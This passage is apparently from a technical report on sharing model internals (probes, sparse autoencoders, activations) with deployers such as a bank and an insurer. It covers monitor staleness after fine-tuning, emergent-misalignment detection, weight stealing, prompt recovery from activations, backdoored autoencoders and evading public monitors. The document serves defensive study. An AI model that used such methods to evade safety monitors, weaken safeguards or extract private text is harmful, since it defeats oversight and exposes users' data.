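$$D_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\tau)\in S} \big|f_i(x,\tau;\theta) - f_i(x,\tau;\theta_0)\big|$$

where x is a text, τ a position in it, θ the current parameters and θ₀ the original ones. The method uses this measure to restrain changes while a model learns a series of tasks. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features. If that holds for other training data, an engineer could read through the features that moved most and ask whether a model trained on bank correspondence had any reason to change them. Galichin and colleagues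 likewise recommend watching how existing features drift over searching for new ones.

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drift can reveal that fine-tuning has made a model dangerous. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

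They used seven directions in the original model's activations, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. To find the harmlessness direction, for instance, they subtracted the average activation under instructions to ignore safety from the average under instructions to be safe. During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated

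$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot d_t$$

where the two averages are over those prompts and d is the direction for trait t. A small statistical model, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, turned the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues called a version of the model dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

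On three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. The size of the drift alone was much less informative, missing 24% of the dangerous versions. A further test compared models trained on good answers with models trained on bad answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the good answers caused 72% as much drift as the bad ones, but only 21% as much predicted misalignment.

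The monitor usually raised the alarm at the point in training when the behaviour changed, so its main advantage over testing the answers is that it needs fewer resources. It also has the same threshold problem. When Nghiem and colleagues switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, the AUC stayed above 0.92, but the old threshold missed about 21.5% of dangerous versions. On a larger Qwen model, one variant of the monitor missed all the dangerous versions until they recalibrated it. On models that started out misaligned, even recalibration didn't restore reliable detection.

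The bank could compute the seven directions itself from the original weights, but the calibration is harder. For that, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model 12 times, in some runs on deliberately harmful data, and had GPT-4o score the answers. A developer could do the calibration once for each model it releases, and every deployer that fine-tunes the model by a similar method could use the result.

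### Attribution baselines

None of these studies tested attribution baselines, and there seems to be no published measurement of how long a baseline stays valid for a language model after fine-tuning. Baselines may hold up less well than probes. A probe depends only on the model's representation staying the same, while an attribution also depends on how the model turns that representation into an output, and fine-tuning is meant to change outputs.

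Fine-tuning can change a model's attributions without changing its output on the same input. Suppose a model computes 2x₁ + x₂. For the input (1, 1) and a reference input of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. If fine-tuning changes the formula to x₁ + 2x₂, the attributions become 1 and 2, although the output is still 3. Laubrock found changes of roughly this kind, in which post-training altered how models used information that probes could read both before and after. The bank should record a new attribution baseline after every fine-tuning run.

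### When to recheck, and who can do it

| Change | What the studies found | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size or number format | About 1 in 1,300 verdicts on prompts changed | Rerun the developer's test prompts |
| Quantization | AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases | Rerun the test prompts and check the threshold |
| LoRA, QLoRA or full fine-tuning | Large drops in 43 to 54% of LoRA and QLoRA cases | Retest on labelled examples, then realign or retrain if necessary |
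| Chat or distilled version of the same base model | Little loss of AUC for harmful requests, but more false alarms on distilled models at the old threshold | Retest on labelled examples and reset the threshold |
| Different model family | Anchored probes often worked and sometimes failed completely | Treat the probe as untested |

A bank with several probes may not have time to retest them all at once. Duan trained a statistical model to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before the update, such as each probe's layer and original accuracy. It ranked probes better than simple averages did for kinds of update that weren't in its training data, but had little advantage for an AI model that wasn't in that data. Its rankings can help the bank decide which probe to test first.

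The retest can be small. If a probe catches 90% of 200 harmful examples, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. The examples should include the kinds of failure specific to the bank. If the probe monitors the agent's actions, they should also include responses as well as prompts.

The bank can realign a probe, reset its threshold and record new reference activations by itself, but the retest requires both the bank's fine-tuned model and the developer's labelled failures. The developer can send those failures more easily than the bank can send a model trained on its customers' letters.

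The developer of the insurer's closed model has the old weights, the new weights and the labelled failures, so it can recheck a probe before switching versions. The insurer can only compare old and new scores on conversations it has labelled itself.

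## What handing over internals costs in confidentiality and misuse

When a developer gives the bank its labelled failures to retest a probe, it also gives the bank a list of prompts that make the model misbehave. Every other artifact also reveals something about the model, its training data or its users. How much this matters depends partly on what outsiders can already learn from an ordinary API.

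### What ordinary outputs reveal

Customers of a closed model could once recover part of its weights from its answers, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The part in question is the last layer, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the final activation, which has h numbers, and W is a matrix with one row per token. The vocabulary is much larger than h, but the scores are computed from only h numbers, so they can vary in only h independent ways. Someone who collects the scores for enough prompts can therefore work out h. For example, if activations have two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, each prompt's three scores can be plotted as a point, and all the points lie on the same plane.

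For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last-layer matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and learned their widths (the number of values in each activation vector), which were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another. They recovered each matrix only up to an unknown change of coordinates, and saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach deeper layers.

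OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack relied on token probabilities and on a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Restricting either has drawbacks, because some customers use the setting to keep outputs in a fixed format, and noisy probabilities are less useful. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), APIs now typically return at most 20 probabilities. A deployer can still ask a model whether it answered truthfully and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", provided both are among the 20 most likely tokens.

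*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends these results one layer deeper and finds that outputs can reveal whether that layer has a narrow bottleneck, which describes its shape but not its weights. The survey by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), *From Models to Services*, describes a tool that identifies which of 42 model versions an application uses, with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. A developer may therefore protect little by not telling the insurer which version it is using.

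Next-token probabilities can also reveal text. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) used them to recover hidden prompts, including system messages, which contain a company's instructions to the model. If the insurer passed these probabilities on to its customers, it could disclose its own instructions.

### Activations can give away the text

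Activations reveal far more than outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s')$$

where s and s′ are prompts and r(s) is the activation at the last token of s. In other words, no two prompts produce the same activation. Exceptions exist, but a model with random starting weights and ordinary training has zero probability of being one. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no matches.

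An activation therefore identifies its prompt in principle. Researchers recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, in an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt. They also recovered every token of 10-token prompts in about two minutes with a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B and about nine minutes with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B. These tests used short prompts and required the model's weights and the activations at every token.

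Longer prompts are also at risk. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) considered an outside auditor who receives activations for safety monitoring and secretly keeps them. From a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token-matching F1 score of 0.87. They also recovered a 384-token message about a family dispute nearly word for word, with occasional errors such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

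The auditor wouldn't need the weights. Dong and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.82 without them on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figure was 0.91 on mental-health messages but only 0.60 on coding questions, which were less like the method's training text. None of the four defences they tried, including quantization and added noise, stopped this version of the attack without making the model much less useful.

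*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) similarly concluded that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text. So if the bank exports activations from its server, it is storing a second copy of its customers' letters. Deleting a letter after 30 days doesn't remove its contents if the bank keeps the activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompts. They point out that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who said in 2024 that a model's parameters are not personal data, was addressing training data, not activations computed from live text.

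A probe's score reveals much less. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a 1,000-token message can contain up to 17,000 bits. A single 16-bit score for the whole message can't identify even one arbitrary token. But scores for all 1,000 tokens total 16,000 bits, and ordinary text needs far fewer than 17 bits per token because it is predictable, so the bank would be safer logging one score per message than one per token.

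### What each artifact discloses

| Artifact | About the model | About training data | About users' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Width, and one direction at one layer | Little, if fitted to hundreds of examples | Little, unless fitted to a few real messages |
| SAE with feature descriptions | Width, and many of the concepts it represents | Any passages quoted as examples | Nothing, unless built from real conversations |
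| Reference activations | Detailed geometry of a layer | The text of any private prompts used | The text of any real messages used |
| Attribution baseline | Which inputs matter most | Little | Little, if averaged |
| Labelled failures | Weak points | The examples themselves | Any real conversations included |
| Live activations through an API | Exact internal states on request | Possible clues to whether the model saw a text | Every prompt, including hidden instructions |

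Anyone can look up the width of an open-weight model, so sharing a probe for it reveals little besides the probe's direction. When an engineer computes that direction by averaging 200 examples, each contributes only 0.5% of the average. A bank that fitted a probe to five real fraud cases should be more careful about sharing it, because each case has more influence on the direction.

The passages used to interpret an SAE's features reveal more than the SAE's weights do. The Qwen team trained its SAEs on in-house pretraining text, so publishing the passages that most activate each feature would expose parts of that text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) dealt with a related problem when it tested whether SAE features could help an auditor uncover what a Chinese model knew about censored topics. The researchers labelled the features using a public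 text collection, after removing passages with keywords on those topics, because the passages alone could have revealed the answers. A developer could likewise describe its features using only public text.

The bank may have more to lose than the developer. Zhou and colleagues describe a large evaluation in which attempts to tell whether a model had seen a text in pretraining barely beat guessing. They consider fine-tuning data more exposed, because there is less of it and it contains more repetition. The bank should therefore be careful about sending a vendor any artifacts built from its fine-tuned model.

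Reference activations recorded on public prompts don't disclose anyone's private text. If the prompts are private, means and covariances are safer to share than individual activations, though not completely safe. If one number in the activation averages 1.0 over nine messages and 1.3 once the bank adds a tenth, the total has risen from 9 to 13, so that number was 4 for the tenth message. Anyone who saw both sets of averages could reconstruct the whole activation this way, and then perhaps the message. The bank should therefore update its published statistics in large batches.

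An attribution baseline is tiny, but it can disclose a trade secret. In the earlier example of a model that computes 2x₁ + x₂, the attributions of 2 and 1 reveal the whole formula. A lender's simple credit model might be reconstructed the same way, though a language model is far too complicated for that. Applicants who knew which inputs mattered most to the credit model could also tailor their answers.

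Live activations would disclose the most about a closed model. They would show its internal states in their true coordinates, which Carlini and colleagues couldn't recover even for the last layer. An insurer deploying the model already has its customers' questions, so it would learn nothing new about its customers. But the model also processes the developer's hidden instructions and its own unpublished reasoning, and activations at those tokens could reveal both.

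### How people could misuse released artifacts

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which directions derived from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) weakened a model's safeguards. A direction that detects harmful requests could therefore also help someone get them answered. Publishing a monitor also lets the people it targets study it. This happened with watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as AI-written, which researchers cited by Zhou and colleagues learned to remove and forge. Ahlers and colleagues also showed that a tampered SAE can change what an otherwise unmodified model writes.

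The tampered SAEs' scores changed relatively little on several standard quality measures, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE is safe. But the tampering takes effect only if the SAE's output replaces the model's own activation. The bank can avoid this by using the SAE only to read features and passing the original activation to the next layer, though it then couldn't use the SAE to suppress unwanted features.

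Some files run malicious code as soon as someone loads them. Zhou and colleagues describe a scan of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that found 91 models and nine dataset scripts of this kind. *Qwen-Scope* distributes its SAEs as PyTorch files, a format that can contain code as well as numbers. The bank should therefore use a loader that accepts only numbers, although nothing suggests that the original files are harmful.

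### How much risk a release adds

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its activations and train a probe on public examples. Publishing a probe for that model saves people time but doesn't let them do anything new. Outsiders can't compute a closed model's activations, so providing these through an API would give them access they don't already have.

Thinking Machines applied a similar test to the weights of its Inkling models. It asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely.

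This argument is fairly strong for a probe that detects harmful requests, because someone who can run the model can probably fit such a probe in an afternoon. There are also other ways to weaken an open model's safeguards, and Zhou and colleagues note that even fine-tuning with no harmful intent can do so.

But convenience matters, because the skill and cost involved still deter some people. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse an open-weight model, but only 20 have the skill and patience to build the tools they need, and a ready-made file would enable 40 more. Those 40 could in theory have built the tools themselves, but wouldn't have. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's accessibility and scope for customisation would make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use.

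The best reason for a developer to publish SAEs is that few deployers can afford to train their own. Few people planning misuse can afford to either, so publishing SAEs would also help them. That help may be small, since Google DeepMind's team found that simpler methods often work at least as well.

People who make the argument from added risk also tend to leave out the developer's own service. If the developer hosts the same model and guards it with the same probe, publishing the probe gives attackers a copy to practise on. A different probe trained on the same examples might fail on similar inputs. Bakker and Louizos found that safety probes often carried over from one model to another, so a probe for an open model might resemble one that guards a closed model. None of these studies tested whether practising on one probe helps attackers evade another.

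Labelled failures should be considered separately because outsiders can't easily recreate them. A list of harmful requests is less sensitive than a list of prompts that got past the model's safeguards. A developer could share the requests, paired with harmless look-alikes, and keep the successful attacks private, though the bank's probe might then be worse at detecting attacks of that kind. If the model is closed, the developer can also fix a weakness before sharing examples of it, but it can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

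### What releasers do about the risk

The Qwen team prohibits using its SAEs for "non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", or to produce and spread harmful content, according to a copy of a *Qwen-Scope* model card on GitCode, a code-hosting site. Violators automatically lose their authorisation. Qwen's card for the SAEs of its 27-billion-parameter chat model has the same warning.

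It isn't clear how this restriction applies to a bank. Reading features to detect fraud doesn't obviously interfere with the model, but suppressing a feature in a commercial product might. Alibaba Cloud's announcement promotes the tools as a way to control a model's outputs and doesn't mention the restriction. The card leaves final interpretation to the project's owner, so a cautious bank would ask for written permission. Someone planning misuse could download the files and ignore the restriction.

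Thinking Machines prefers to limit access before release, because nobody can take back published weights. The stages could include monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It also warns that the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will come too late to use.

The plan is about weights, but it would also suit probes. A developer could first return only the probe's scores, then give the probe to a few companies that run the model, and publish it if those companies found that it caught real failures and was hard to evade.

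Hosted fine-tuning would also address staleness. If the bank fine-tuned its model on the developer's servers, the developer could refit a private probe to each new version. But the bank would have to send its customers' letters to the developer, and it may have chosen an open-weight model to avoid that.

### What each remedy protects

| Remedy | What it protects | What the deployer loses |
|---|---|---|
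| Scores only | Activations, weights and the probe | The ability to inspect or adapt the monitor |
| Aggregate statistics | The text of individual messages | Comparisons of individual prompts, which realignment requires |
| Vetted recipients | Artifacts too sensitive to publish | Time, and possibly access if it is small or unknown |
| Contracts | Trade secrets, and limits on use | Freedom to share files and findings |
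| Signed files | The deployer, against tampering | Very little |
| A second monitor kept private | Detection after attackers have studied the public monitor | Knowledge of what the second monitor does |

Giving deployers only a probe's scores doesn't always keep the probe secret. If the model's weights are public, deployers can compute the activations behind the scores, and with exact scores they can soon work out the 4,097 unknown parameters of a linear probe. Rounded scores disclose less, but they also make it harder for deployers to set a precise threshold. The risk is lower for a closed model, because deployers can't compute its activations.

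Confidentiality contracts work best with companies that have something to lose by breaking them. A developer could send the bank a probe and labelled failures on condition that the bank keeps them confidential. This would be more useful than withholding them under the trade-secret proviso in EU law. The bank would probably comply, since a breach could lead to a lawsuit and end its access to updates, but the contract wouldn't bind someone else who obtained a leaked copy.

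A signature shows only that a file came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. The developer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If someone changes even one number in the file, the check fails. A valid signature doesn't show that the probe is accurate or that the developer's own systems were secure. If the bank realigns the probe, it needs to sign the new version itself.

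A private second monitor limits the damage when attackers learn to evade a public one. Suppose the public monitor catches 90% of attacks and the private one catches 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 98%. If attackers learn to evade the public monitor completely, the private one still catches 80%, provided the same methods don't also work against it. The insurer's developer can run both monitors because it sees the traffic. The bank would have to build its own private monitor, which is another reason to give it a recipe. If the bank adds its own examples, attackers won't have an exact copy to practise on.

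Special hardware could protect both the developer and the insurer. Some chips can run a model in a sealed environment that even the server's owner can't read. Zhou and colleagues report that on one generation of NVIDIA chips, this slows most language-model requests by less than 7%. In principle, the insurer's probe could run there alongside the developer's model without either company seeing the other's files. But the insurer couldn't set this up alone. Of the 50 defences Zhou and colleagues reviewed, customers can adopt 20 without the provider's help, and none of those 20 rely on cryptography or special hardware.

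### Access for auditors and access for deployers

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss important problems. With access to a model's internals, auditors can search for failures more thoroughly and investigate their causes. They could do this without receiving the weights, by running their tests through a special interface or at a secure site, with legal agreements to protect what they learn.

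Dong and colleagues' findings are a reason to limit which activations an auditor receives. If the auditor uses invented prompts, the activations can't expose any customer. If the auditor needs real traffic, it could run its analysis on the developer's servers and take away only the results.

The case for giving auditors this access doesn't fully extend to deployers. An auditor might need it for a few weeks, while the insurer would need it for as long as it used the model. Some deployers also compete with the developer, and there are many more of them. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking an artifact in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

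$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for ten auditors but more than 99% for 500 deployers. The 1% is illustrative, but it shows why vetting can protect a secret shared with a few auditors but not one shared with all of a developer's customers.

Deployers could still use the part of the proposal that keeps the weights and activations on the developer's servers. The insurer could have the developer train a private probe on the insurer's labelled conversations, and could also submit code for its own test and receive only the results. The developer would have to check that the code didn't copy activations into the results. An auditor with fuller access could then confirm that the scores came from the right model and the right probe, without showing either to the insurer.
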